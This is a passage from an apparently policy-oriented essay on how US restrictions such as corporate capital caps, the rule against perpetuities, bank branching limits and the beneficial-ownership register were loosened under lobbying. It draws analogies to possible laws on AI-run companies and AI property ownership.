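Between 1888 and 1896 New Jersey rewrote its law to let companies own shares in other companies. James B. Dill, a corporate lawyer, promoted the law to businesses and helped set up a firm that handled the paperwork for those that incorporated there. New Jersey also let companies formed there do all their business elsewhere. A manufacturer could keep its factory, staff and customers in New York and have only a nominal office in New Jersey.

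In return, the state collected incorporation fees and franchise taxes. Christopher Grandy argues in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (1989) that this trade grew out of the federal system and the structure of New Jersey's economy. The trade suits small states best. If charters brought in $2 million a year, they would cover 40% of a $5 million state budget but only 4% of a $50 million one. Most of any harm from giant companies also falls on people outside the small state, who can't vote there.

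New Jersey incorporated 1,336 companies, with a combined authorised capital of more than $2 billion, in the first seven months of 1899. The seven largest trusts of 1904 were all New Jersey companies.

New York loosened its limits in stages. It removed its cap on company capital in 1890, after companies had started leaving for New Jersey. In 1892 the governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. Later that year the legislature passed a new company law that let companies own shares in other companies. The state was still losing business in 1899, when its comptroller complained that the tax list reflected little of the boom, and the legislature revised the law again in 1901. Massachusetts revised its law in 1903 because of the same competition.

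Brandeis concluded that the leading industrial states dropped the limits because they were losing revenue and control as companies incorporated elsewhere to avoid them, not because they had come to think the limits were wrong. New York's sequence of laws supports this, though his own list of dates also shows that many states were slow to act.

| State | Last cap on a company's capital | Year removed |
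|---|---|---|
| New York | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts (manufacturing) | $1 million | 1899 |
| Pennsylvania | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel | 1905 |
| New Hampshire | $5 million | 1919 |
| Michigan | $50 million | 1921 |

Missouri kept a cap until 1927, and Texas still had one for certain companies when Brandeis wrote. A limit can evidently remain law for decades after it has become easy to avoid, perhaps because the companies that objected to it have already gone to other states and nobody is left to campaign against it.

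### New Jersey tightens its law, then reverses

In February 1913 Woodrow Wilson, then governor of New Jersey and president-elect, signed seven antitrust acts known as the Seven Sisters. They restricted holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. Delaware had copied much of New Jersey's earlier corporate law in 1899, and businesses incorporated there instead. New Jersey had repealed most of the acts by 1920 but never regained its lead in incorporations.

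Wilson may not have been solely responsible for the 1913 acts. Grandy links Delaware's rise to changes in New Jersey's economic structure. If those changes made New Jersey less dependent on charter fees, the state had less to lose by offending the companies that paid them, and the changes would partly explain the acts.

In either case, New Jersey could not restore the limits for the rest of the country, or even for companies willing to re-register in another state. A state that licensed AI-run companies and then regretted it would have the same problem once another state copied its law. Delaware, which won the earlier contest, has had its own proposal for AI-run companies since 2026.

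### Whether the competition did harm

Brandeis wrote in his dissent that the race between states "was one not of diligence, but of laxity". By then, 200 companies outside banking controlled about a quarter of national wealth, and he called the result a Frankenstein monster that the states had created.

The law professor Ralph Winter defended competition between states in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977). He argued that if Delaware's law let managers cheat shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it harder to raise money, and a low share price could attract a takeover in which the managers lost their jobs. Managers therefore have reason to choose a state whose law investors like, and states have reason to provide one. *Nineteenth-Century Jurisdictional Competition in the Granting of Corporate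 Privileges* (Butler 1985) begins by noting how rarely governments have voluntarily cut back regulation. Someone who thinks the old limits were mostly harmful could be glad that competition removed them.

Winter's argument is a good answer to worries about shareholders, but Brandeis was mainly worried about other people. A share price reflects what investors expect to receive, not the losses of a shopkeeper whom a chain drives out of business, and a monopoly's overcharging may even raise it. Competition over AI company law would probably have the same weakness. Sponsors and token holders would favour a state whose law protected them from each other, but would have little reason to choose one that protected strangers an AI agent might injure.

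### The rule against perpetuities

The data on the competition for trusts is much better. The trustees, who can be banks, hold the property as nominees but usually have wide powers of their own.

The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future the creator of a trust can control who gets the property. It voids a gift unless the gift is certain from the start to take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone then alive.

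Suppose Ann dies and leaves $1 million in trust. Her son Ben gets the income for life, then Ben's children get it for their lives, and then Ben's grandchildren share the money. The gift to Ben's children is valid, because they become entitled when Ben dies, and Ben was alive at the start. The gift to the grandchildren is void, because Ben might have another child after Ann's death. It would not be certain who all the grandchildren were until that child died, which might be more than 21 years after the death of everyone who was alive when Ann died.

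The rule reflected the view that people can plan sensibly for relatives they know and for the next generation until it grows up, but not for strangers a century later. It also stopped families from tying up land indefinitely. In practice, a careful lawyer could make a trust last about a hundred years.

The rule was notorious for absurd results, such as voiding a gift because a married man might one day marry a woman who had not yet been born. Reformers began softening it in the 1950s, and a 1986 model law, which about half the states adopted in some form, gave doubtful gifts 90 years to take effect. The reformers argued bitterly over the details but agreed that there should be a limit.

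### The tax change that made the rule expensive

*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) traces the decline of the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, to a federal tax law. Before 1986, a family could avoid estate tax by giving each generation only the income from a trust. An heir's right to the income ended at death, so the trust was not taxed as part of the heir's estate. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on transfers that skip a generation and set it at the top rate of estate tax.

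But each person could put a certain amount, originally $1 million, into a trust, and that money and its growth stayed exempt from this tax for as long as the trust lasted. Congress left any time limit to the states' rules on perpetuities, so in a state without such a rule the exemption could last forever.

One estate planner calculated that $1 million growing at 5% a year after tax would be worth about $131.5 million after a century in a perpetual trust exempt from transfer tax, but about $10.4 million if the tax were charged every 25 years. A client who saw both figures would probably ask for the trust, although Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubt the assumptions behind them, including a century of steady growth.

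Idaho abolished the rule in 1957, Wisconsin in 1969 and South Dakota in 1983, all before the tax, and few people took notice. In 1985 the average trust account in each of these states was worth between $224,000 and $257,000, compared with $393,000 nationally. *Perpetuities or Taxes*, by the same two researchers, examined the years before the tax more closely and found that abolition had brought states no extra trust business.

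The rule had existed for centuries with little lobbying against it. It became worth attacking only when a tax exemption made it expensive. A ban on ownership by AIs might likewise attract little opposition for years, until a change in another law, such as a tax break for registered AI-run companies, made the ban expensive.

### Banks, lawyers and a fishing trip

A New York family could set up a perpetual trust under South Dakota law without leaving New York. Its lawyer would usually advise it to appoint a South Dakota bank or trust company as trustee and keep the money in that state, so that courts elsewhere would be more likely to respect the choice of law. The trustee collected fees every year. In 2004 the Northern Trust Company in Chicago charged $28,500 a year for a $3 million trust and $67,500 for a $10 million one.

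Delaware abolished the rule against perpetuities for most trust property in 1995. According to the bill's official summary, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware" in attracting trusts. Eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000, and nine more by late 2005. Some of them kept a nominal limit, such as 1,000 years in Utah and Wyoming.

New Jersey's bankers' association sponsored the state's bill so that its members would not lose business to Delaware, South Dakota and Alaska. The legal scholar Joel Dobris summed up the politics: "When the bankers want something, they get it." Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found little or no debate in the legislatures about the rule's merits. In an article quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sitkoff and a co-author later wrote that lawyers and bankers had lobbied successfully in a majority of states.

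Alaska went further in 1997 and let people shield their own money from creditors. Traditionally, a surgeon who put his savings in a trust for his own benefit could still lose them to a patient he injured. Alaska's law generally prevented the patient from taking them unless the surgeon had set up the trust fraudulently. A New York trust lawyer, his brother and an Alaskan lawyer had the idea on a fishing trip and drafted the statute. The brother later ran the Alaska Trust Company. Delaware passed a similar law the same year, and at least seven states had one by 2005.

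Three people in a boat hardly face Olson's problem of getting a group to organise. A few lawyers who wanted a state to shield the sponsors of AI agents from lawsuits could organise just as easily.

### How much money moved

To measure the effect of abolition, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the annual reports that banks and trust companies filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003. They compared the change in a state's trust assets after abolition with the change over the same years in states that kept the rule. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as Delaware's popularity with trusts, and of national events, such as a fall in the stock market. They also controlled for population, income and other changes in trust law.

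Abolishing the rule raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or roughly 20%, and its average account size by about $200,000. Seventeen states had abolished the rule by then, which implies that about $100 billion had moved, around a tenth of all reported trust assets. That total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion, and it leaves out assets held by trustees who do not report to federal regulators. The data do not separate money in new trusts from money in old trusts that changed states.

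Bank mergers could have produced a false result, because a merged bank might report all its trusts at its headquarters. The researchers found only one large merger that could have exaggerated the effect and excluded the two states involved for the affected years. Average account size, which mergers should distort less, also rose after abolition.

The study found no measurable gain in states that abolished the rule but taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere. States that abolished it and did not tax such trusts gained about $14 billion each, or perhaps $7.5 billion on a more cautious estimate. Maryland, which taxed incoming trusts, fell far behind Delaware. In Illinois, which did not tax them, the average account grew from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years of abolition.

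The states that won this business therefore received almost no direct revenue from it. They did not tax the trusts, and no state charges a fee for creating one. New Jersey had sold company charters partly to raise revenue, but the fees from perpetual trusts went to banks. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimate that trustees' fees on the $100 billion were perhaps $1 billion a year. States may have collected some of that indirectly by taxing banks and their employees, but the researchers conclude that local banks and lawyers drove the competition. This is good evidence for premise 6, that lawmakers respond to organised groups, because legislators passed these laws without an obvious gain to the state budget.

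### How many states have changed the rule

McCouch's *Who Killed the Rule Against Perpetuities?* reports that more than half the states abolished or substantially weakened the rule over about two decades. The number has kept growing. Minnesota now allows trusts to last 500 years, and Gislason & Hunter's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* counts more than 30 other states that allow them to last more than 90 years. The law firm's count includes both states with no limit and states with a very long one. Texas has moved to 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026).

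States that have already changed their law still compete for trust business. Greenleaf Trust's *The Modern Trust* (2026) reports a ranking that puts South Dakota, Nevada, Tennessee, Alaska and Delaware in the top tier. The ranking considers several features of trust law, so a state that has dropped the limit can still lose business to one with better terms.

Nine state constitutions prohibit perpetuities, but five of those states passed laws allowing perpetual trusts anyway, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014). The Arkansas constitution calls perpetuities "contrary to the genius of a republic", and Bundy and Bundy (2026), in *Private Wealth 2026*, describe the state as modernising its rule within that limit. Opponents of AI ownership might hope to put a ban in a state constitution, but they would still need someone willing to go to court if the legislature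 ignored it.

### Who gained

A company or a trust has no interests of its own, so any gain from loosening the limits on it goes to people. When states loosened company law, much of the gain went to the owners and managers of large businesses, who could now combine with rivals in a form that the courts accepted. They would have been a strong lobby in any state. Dill and others who sold incorporation services also gained, as did New Jersey's treasury.

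The family members who gained from perpetual trusts could not have lobbied for them because they had not been born. An ordinary trust could already provide for a donor's children, grandchildren and often great-grandchildren. If the donor had a living grandchild when the trust began, abolishing the time limit first made a difference to the great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of the donor's genes. Donors may have liked the idea of founding a dynasty, but banks and lawyers earned fees from the trusts immediately.

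Trustees' role complicates the earlier prediction that nominees would defend the restriction they profit from. Trustees are paid nominees, yet they campaigned to remove the time limit on trusts. Abolition didn't threaten their business, because a perpetual trust still needs a trustee, and it let them hold more property for longer. A state law that allowed AI-run companies but required each one to have a local sponsor would likewise bring nominees new customers. Local banks, lawyers and registration firms would have good reason to ask for such a law, even if they had never dealt with an AI agent.

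The losses were spread thinly. Congressional staff estimated in 2005 that closing the tax loophole would raise $300 million over ten years, or about 10 cents a year for each American, while trustees' fees were perhaps $1 billion a year. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach doubted the estimate but could not produce their own, so the true loss may be much larger. The estimate also omits the effect on inequality, which worries many critics. The law professor Ray Madoff blamed banking lobbyists for encouraging states to let the rich provide for their heirs forever, according to ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says*. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, calls perpetual trusts a growing and vastly underreported problem.

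Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found it hard to imagine any group lobbying to bring the rule back. AI ownership already has organised opponents, so a bill giving AI systems the right to own property would be much harder to pass than the trust bills were. A technical amendment letting a company name software as its manager might pass with as little debate as the trust bills did.

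## Bank branches, cannabis banking and the US company ownership register

The bankers and lawyers who ended the limits on family trusts met hardly any organised opposition. Large banks that wanted to open branches had to fight thousands of small banks for decades. Cannabis businesses have trade associations, many customers and repeated majorities in the House of Representatives, but Congress has not passed the banking law they want. Small companies that objected to a federal register of company owners lost in the higher courts, then got most of what they wanted from the Treasury.

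### A ban that protected small banks

In 1970 an Illinois bank could not open a branch anywhere. Sixteen states had "unit banking" laws of this kind, and many others restricted where in the state a bank could expand. No state let banks from other states open branches.

Kroszner and Strahan (1999), in *What Drives Deregulation?*, trace these limits to the way early state governments raised money. The Constitution had stopped the states from issuing paper money and taxing trade between them, so they raised money from banks by selling charters, taxing banks and owning shares in them. Early in the nineteenth century, Massachusetts and Delaware got more than half their revenue this way. A bank with a local monopoly could pay the state more, and a bank chartered elsewhere paid it no charter fee, so states had reason to keep competitors out.

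Small banks gained most from the branching limits, which shielded them from larger and more efficient rivals, and their customers bore the cost. According to *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, banks' operating costs and loan losses fell sharply after states lifted the limits, and borrowers got most of the savings through lower interest rates. Much of the improvement came from well-run banks growing at the expense of badly run ones. Owners of badly run banks therefore had a great deal to lose from reform, while borrowers probably didn't know that branching laws were making their interest rates slightly higher.

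In many states, large banks could partly get around branching limits through a holding company that owned several banks, but it had to run them separately. Customers of one bank could not access their money through another, and each bank needed its own back office. The most important reform let a holding company merge its banks into one network. Thirty-nine states still prevented this at the start of 1970, but by 1994 all of them except Iowa allowed it. That year Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which opened the way to interstate branches, and only Texas and Montana opted out.

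Many states let banks enter a town by buying a bank there before they let them open new branches. Alabama allowed branching by purchase in 1981 but did not allow new branches statewide until 1990. Kroszner and Strahan suggest that this order let existing banks keep part of the value of their protection, because a newcomer had to pay one of them to enter the market. This was a milder form of the buyout that Dublin offered its taxi operators. A legislature could offer nominees something similar by requiring AI-run companies to buy an existing licensed sponsor before operating.

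### Which states moved first

Because the states acted in different years, Kroszner and Strahan could look for what the early reformers had in common. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. An actuary might use one to estimate how smoking changes a 70-year-old's chance of dying before 71. Here the event is reform, and the chance is

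*h* = *p* × *t*^(*p* − 1) × exp(*x* · *β*)

Here *t* is the number of years since 1970, *x* is a list of the state's characteristics in that year, and *β* measures how much each characteristic raises or lowers the chance. If *p* is above 1, the chance rises over time even when nothing about the state changes. The data covered the 39 states up to 1992, with 637 yearly observations. The average wait for reform was 15.8 years.

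They measured the strength of small banks by the share of a state's bank assets held by banks below the state's median size. This share averaged 11% and ranged from 1% to 23%. A share one standard deviation (5 percentage points) higher made the wait about 30%, or 4.7 years, longer. The table gives the same calculation for the other characteristics that mattered.

| One standard deviation more of this | Change in the wait for reform |
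|---|---|
| Small banks' share of bank assets | 4.7 years longer |
| Small banks' capital, relative to large banks' | 2.4 years longer |
| Insurance industry's relative size, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years longer |
| Share of firms with fewer than 20 employees | about 3 years shorter |
| Democratic control of the state government | about 2 years longer |

Small firms depend heavily on banks for credit, so they stood to gain when a local bank lost its monopoly. Insurers stood to lose in states where banks could sell insurance, because a bank with branches in every town would be a strong competitor.

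The small-bank result is the most useful because public-interest and organised-interest theories predict opposite outcomes. Legislators acted latest in the states where small banks were strongest, as Stigler and Peltzman's theories of organised interests would predict. If legislators had been pursuing the public interest, they should have acted earliest in those states, where the most customers were stuck with inefficient banks. High loan rates also had no measurable effect, although a public-interest theory would predict that they hasten reform. The finding on small firms fits either theory.

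The insurance result is weaker. It disappeared when the model controlled for region, while the results on small banks and small firms held up. Adding population density to the model made no difference, which counts against the possibility that states with many small banks were also rural and suspicious of big-city finance. Small banks and insurers were also right to worry about reform, because small banks lost market share afterwards, and the insurance industry shrank relative to banking in states where banks could sell insurance.

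Congress divided along similar lines. In November 1991 the House voted by 210 to 208 to add interstate branching to a larger banking bill, which it later defeated. A member's chance of voting yes was about 17 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the small-bank share of the member's state. Small firms, the customers who had seemed to matter in the states, had no clear effect this time.

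The opponents of reform matter as much as its supporters for the argument about AI. The strongest influence on branching law seems to have been the power of the people the restriction protected, and a prediction based only on how much token holders and sponsors would gain leaves out that kind of influence.

### When the protection lost its value

The model explains which states reformed first, but not why reform accelerated in the 1970s after at least thirty years of little change. Kroszner and Strahan think that technology had made the restriction less valuable to its defenders. Cash machines, whose number rose from 9,750 in 1978 to nearly 123,000 in 1995, made customers less dependent on their local bank. Savers could also use money market funds by post and telephone. Banks' share of the money Americans kept in bank deposits and these funds fell from 100% in 1970 to 77% in 1995.

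A small-town banker's main advantage in lending had been knowing who would repay. Credit scoring also let distant banks judge borrowers from their records, so the large banks had more to gain from entering local markets.

In a hypothetical example, a town's only bank earns an extra $500,000 a year because no other bank can open there, while a large bank would make $200,000 a year by entering. The local bank can therefore outspend the large one on lobbying. If its customers then move some of their savings elsewhere, its extra profit might fall to $300,000, while credit scoring might raise the large bank's prospective profit to $400,000. The large bank could then outspend the local one, even though public opinion hasn't changed.

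This part of the explanation is harder to test. The new technology reached every state at roughly the same time, so comparing states can't separate its effect from that of other national changes. Kroszner and Strahan acknowledge that a general turn against government regulation could explain the same acceleration. The timing of small banks' decline does at least fit, because it was under way before most of the reforms. Their share of the country's bank assets fell from 24% in 1960 to 18% in 1970 and 8% by 1995.

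In the earlier example of the agent with $100 million, better workarounds weakened the token holders' demand for repeal. The history of bank branching suggests that workarounds can also weaken opposition to repeal. A nominee whose clients can keep their money safely in crypto wallets has a smaller fee to protect. The outcome depends on which side loses interest faster. The large banks still wanted repeal because cash machines and holding companies could not give them a single network of branches. AI agents and their sponsors might also keep wanting repeal for as long as workarounds could not give them something valuable, such as a loan contract that a court would enforce.

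### Licensed shops without bank accounts

Cannabis shops that are licensed and taxed by their state can still struggle to open a bank account, because most marijuana sales remain illegal under federal law. Their revenue is therefore the proceeds of a federal crime, and a bank that accepts it risks prosecution for money laundering. In 2014 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) told banks how they could serve such businesses by filing regular reports on them. Some banks and credit unions do this, often for high fees, but guidance cannot change criminal law, and most large banks stay away. Many shops therefore deal largely in cash, which attracts robbers, and find it hard to get ordinary loans.

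Ed Perlmutter, a Democratic congressman from Colorado, introduced a bill to fix this in 2013. Its later versions, the SAFE and SAFER Banking Acts, would stop federal regulators from punishing a bank just for serving a state-licensed cannabis business. The National Cannabis Industry Association, the American Bankers Association and the credit unions' trade groups lobbied for the change.

The House has passed the measure seven times, according to Law360's *Congress Members Reintroduce Cannabis Banking Bill Again*, sometimes as part of larger bills. The best known of these votes, in September 2019, was 321 to 103. The Senate has never passed it. In September 2023 the Senate Banking Committee approved the SAFER version 14 to 9, but the full Senate did not vote on it. Members of both parties have since reintroduced the bill.

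The industry has recently got more from federal agencies than from Congress. On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department announced an order that moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, a less restrictive class of controlled drugs. Among other things, this frees sellers from a tax rule that denies drug traffickers ordinary business deductions. Medical businesses have to register to get the order's protection. *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* (Angell, 2026) reports that the Drug Enforcement Administration has approved more than 900 applicants in seven states but rejected others in at least six states and Washington, D.C. Shops that sell for recreational use gained nothing from the order.

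Opponents are challenging the order in court, but an appeals court refused to suspend it while the case proceeds, as Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling* reports. A broader proposal to reschedule marijuana was awaiting a judge's decision in early November. The House has backed a provision to block that proposal, but the Senate Appropriations Committee left the provision out of its own plan, according to Angell (2026), in *Senate Panel Proposes Extending State Medical Marijuana Protections, Without House's Anti-Rescheduling Provision*.

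None of this has replaced the banking bill. In November 2026, sixteen governors asked Congress to pass it, citing the rescheduling as a reason to act (Angell, 2026, *16 Governors From Across The U.S. Push Congress*). One of them, Andy Beshear of Kentucky, wanted the bill to support his state's new medical cannabis programme.

### Why a paying industry kept losing

Olson's problem of getting a group to organise does not explain this record, because cannabis companies formed associations and hired lobbyists. Some of the companies are also large enough to pay for a campaign alone. Angell's news site, Marijuana Moment, reports that six companies run more than half of Pennsylvania's medical dispensaries.

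The Senate's rules partly explain this. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 opponents can block a bill that a majority supports. The majority leader can also block a bill by declining to schedule a vote, and a large majority in the House can't overcome either obstacle.

The bill's supporters also wanted different things. In 2021 and 2022 leading Senate Democrats pushed a wider legalisation bill, and some reformers feared that passing the banking bill would remove the pressure to help people with cannabis convictions. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, opposed adding the banking measure to a defence bill in December 2022. Supporters of AI economic rights could be similarly divided. Sponsors might settle for liability shields and bank access, while people who think AI systems deserve rights might oppose a deal that left them out.

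A bank account is very important to a dispensary, but cannabis deposits would be a small part of a large bank's business. The American Bankers Association supported the bill, but it also wanted many other things from Congress and was probably unwilling to give up much to get it passed.

Credit unions that already charge dispensaries high fees are in roughly the position of nominees. Full access to banking would bring them competitors, so the earlier analysis suggests that they should defend the restriction. Their trade bodies supported loosening it, but most members of those bodies did not serve cannabis clients, so their support is weak evidence of what the few that did would have preferred. The bill would also have given those few a reason to support it by lowering their legal risk, much as a liability shield could lead a nominee to support looser rules.

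More campaign money probably would not have made the difference. Republican lawmakers backed by the marijuana industry lost their elections in November 2026, according to *Senate panel pushes to extend federal medical cannabis protections* (Angell, 2026). They may have lost for reasons unrelated to cannabis, but a legislator who noticed these losses would have less reason to take an unpopular position in return for a donation.

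The most direct lesson for AI-run companies is that choosing a state with favorable company law doesn't exempt them from federal money-laundering law. A small state might charter companies run by AI agents, as some states license cannabis shops, but banks might still refuse them accounts. The sponsors would then have to win in Congress or persuade a federal agency. Meanwhile, their businesses would be profitable and legal under state law but have limited access to banking, as cannabis companies have for more than a decade.

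### A register of the people behind companies

Many American companies named their owners in tax filings, but until recently the federal government had no general register of the people who owned or controlled them. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, was meant to create one. It was aimed at money launderers, tax evaders and others who hide behind anonymous companies. Congress passed it as part of a defence bill over President Trump's veto, though his main objections were to other parts of the bill.

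Companies had to give FinCEN the names of their "beneficial owners". Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) explains that these were people who owned at least 25% of the business or exerted "substantial control" over it. A company therefore had to name someone who owned only 10% but made all its important decisions. Reporting began in January 2024 and covered tens of millions of companies, most of them small.

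Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes what followed. Businesses and their associations sued, arguing that Congress had no power to demand this information. In late 2024 and early 2025, two federal courts each suspended the requirement nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted one suspension in January 2025, but the other stayed in force until 18 February. Less than two weeks after reporting became compulsory again, the Treasury said it would not penalise American citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule later in March exempted domestic companies altogether.

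In December 2025 the appeals court rejected the challengers' broad constitutional attack and held that the Act was within Congress's power over commerce. By then the exemption had given the challengers what they wanted in practice. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made it permanent and announced that it would delete the information it already held on Americans. Some foreign companies registered in the United States must still report, but only about owners who are not American.

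This campaign doesn't fit the pattern of concentrated benefits, because filing the form was a small burden for each of millions of owners, most of whom would never have formed a lobby over it. But small firms had already joined the National Small Business Association and the National Federation of Independent Business for other reasons, so nobody had to persuade millions of people to organise. The administration was also sympathetic. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the requirement burdensome for "millions of law-abiding business owners".

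The people who gained most per head were probably those with something serious to hide, and they did not need to lobby. Fagan's secret owner of an untraceable AI agent would be in the same position. He could not campaign openly against disclosure, but he would benefit if shopkeepers and builders who object to the paperwork did so.

### What a rule against nominees would need

If Congress banned people from holding companies on behalf of AI agents, or required a licence to do so, investigators would first have to find out who owned a company and who was directing it. Henry VIII's ministers had the same difficulty with English land, and their bill to make landowners register their nominees failed. The Irish parliament instead rewarded informers, who could question a suspected nominee under oath.

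The register would have been a better tool than either, but an incomplete one, because it recorded only human beings. If an agent ran a company through a nominee named Tom, the form would have listed Tom but not the agent. An investigator would still have had Tom's name, and could have noticed if he was listed as the owner of 400 companies, too many for him to run. Domestic companies have not had to file or update their entries since the exemption, so whatever remains of the list is going out of date.

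Banks are now the main check on who is behind a company. According to Morrison Foerster, they must still ask when a company first opens an account, but since February 2026 they have had to ask again only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answer or if their own risk procedures call for it. An AI agent could take over a company that already has an account, and the bank might not ask about the change for years. A company that kept all its money in its own crypto wallet might never have to answer a bank's questions.

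### Loosening without a vote to repeal

Congress has never repealed the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury, which administers it, exempted nearly everyone the law covered. For a lobby, such an exemption has clear advantages over a bill, because it doesn't need 60 votes in the Senate and few members of the public follow Treasury rules. Premise 6 is about lawmakers, but officials who can grant exemptions may be easier to persuade.

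Even after it had its exemption, the National Small Business Association asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down so that no later administration could apply it to domestic companies again, according to Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told*. The government urged the court not to take the case, arguing that the new rule might leave nothing to decide, as MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot* reports. On the first day of its 2026 term, the court turned down both that case and one from the National Federation of Independent Business.

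A court could also strike down the exemption. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to cancel both the interim and the final rule, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN had no authority to rewrite the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover. They are also trying to stop the deletion of the data, which they say would break federal record-keeping rules and could deprive investigators of evidence.

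If FinCEN deletes the records, a later government that wanted to restore the register would have to collect them again from millions of owners who had good reason to think they no longer had to report. A ban on nominees for AI agents could end up the same way, still in law but with most nominees exempt and no list of who they were.

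## Election money from crypto and AI companies

Cannabis companies have lobbied for more than a decade without getting the banking law they want. Crypto companies also complained about federal rules, but they spent far more on elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed one of the two laws they most wanted. Millions of voters own cryptocurrency, so the industry can claim to speak for them. Firms that sell AI agents' tokens might one day make a similar claim. AI companies copied crypto's methods for the 2026 midterm elections but gained little from the spending.

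### How Fairshake chooses its races

Fairshake is the crypto industry's main super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigning but can't give money to candidates. It has two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which supports Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supports Democrats. Most of its money has come from the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Each company had enough at stake to pay for a large campaign alone, so they hardly faced Olson's problem of getting a group to organise.

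The Fairshake network spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections, including about $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had long criticised crypto. It spent about another $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. When Brown lost, Fairshake said he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts".

The spending was meant to warn other senators. If spending $40 million against one senator persuades 20 others to be more accommodating, the lobby has paid $2 million for each of them, and it need not spend more while they still believe the threat. Fairshake's unspent money helps keep the threat credible.

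Most of the races Fairshake enters are much safer. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which crypto committees give fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards friendly politicians and raises the committees' success rate. A committee that backed 90 certain winners and lost all ten of its close races could still report a 90% success rate.

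After the 2026 midterms, Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates.

Crypto groups spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*), though *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts the total at roughly $200 million. The most expensive contest was again in Ohio, where Brown was trying to return to the Senate. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown, who won. Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets,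 also lost despite their support.

They did better in primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive races backed winners. Primaries have fewer voters and usually attract less outside money, so a few million dollars can make more difference. In the general election, their main success in a close race was in Nebraska, where Fairshake spent about $13.5 million opposing Dan Osborn, an independent challenging a Republican member of the Senate Banking Committee.

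Fairshake's advertisements seldom mention crypto. Its campaign against Porter, for example, attacked her over political donations. An election decided by such advertisements is weak evidence of what voters think of crypto, but it can still make politicians wary of opposing the industry.

### The people who own crypto

In the Federal Reserve's household survey for 2023, 7% of American adults said they had held or used cryptocurrency in the previous year, down from 12% in 2021. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 17% had invested in, traded or used it at some point. These percentages imply roughly 18 million recent users and 44 million people who have ever used it. Neither figure measures how many people would choose a candidate because of crypto.

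Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto in 2023 to turn some crypto holders into a political group, and paid to organise them much as governments had paid to organise farmers into Farm Bureaus. The group grades politicians on their attitude to crypto, endorses candidates and encourages supporters to contact Congress. It has claimed more than two million supporters, but joining is free and takes a few minutes, so that number is weak evidence that they will vote based on crypto policy.

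The group's endorsements are weak evidence too. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that 82% of the candidates the group endorsed in 2024 already had at least a 75% chance of winning. Of the 39 candidates in that count, 32 were incumbents.

The holders' votes seem unlikely to have decided the 2024 race in Ohio, which Brown lost by about 3.6 percentage points. If 7% of Ohio's voters owned crypto, about a quarter of them would have had to switch from Brown to his opponent because of the issue to produce that margin, and many of them would have voted Republican anyway. Donald Trump's 11-point win in the state on the same day is a much simpler explanation. In 2026 Democrats did well across the country, and Brown won despite even heavier spending against him.

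The holders and the companies also want different things. An exchange earns fees when people trade, whether or not the traders make money. Holders want prices to rise, and they benefit from rules against fraud that the exchange might find expensive. Stand With Crypto lets the companies present their demands as those of ordinary investors. Many investors may agree with those demands, but the two groups should not be treated as one lobby.

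Tokens tied to AI agents could create a similar partnership. The exchanges and launch services that earn fees from the tokens would probably organise it, because they are few and have large stakes. They would want tokens to be easy to issue and trade, which a law could allow without letting any agent own property. Such a law might also satisfy holders of GOAT, Truth Terminal's memecoin.

### What the industry got

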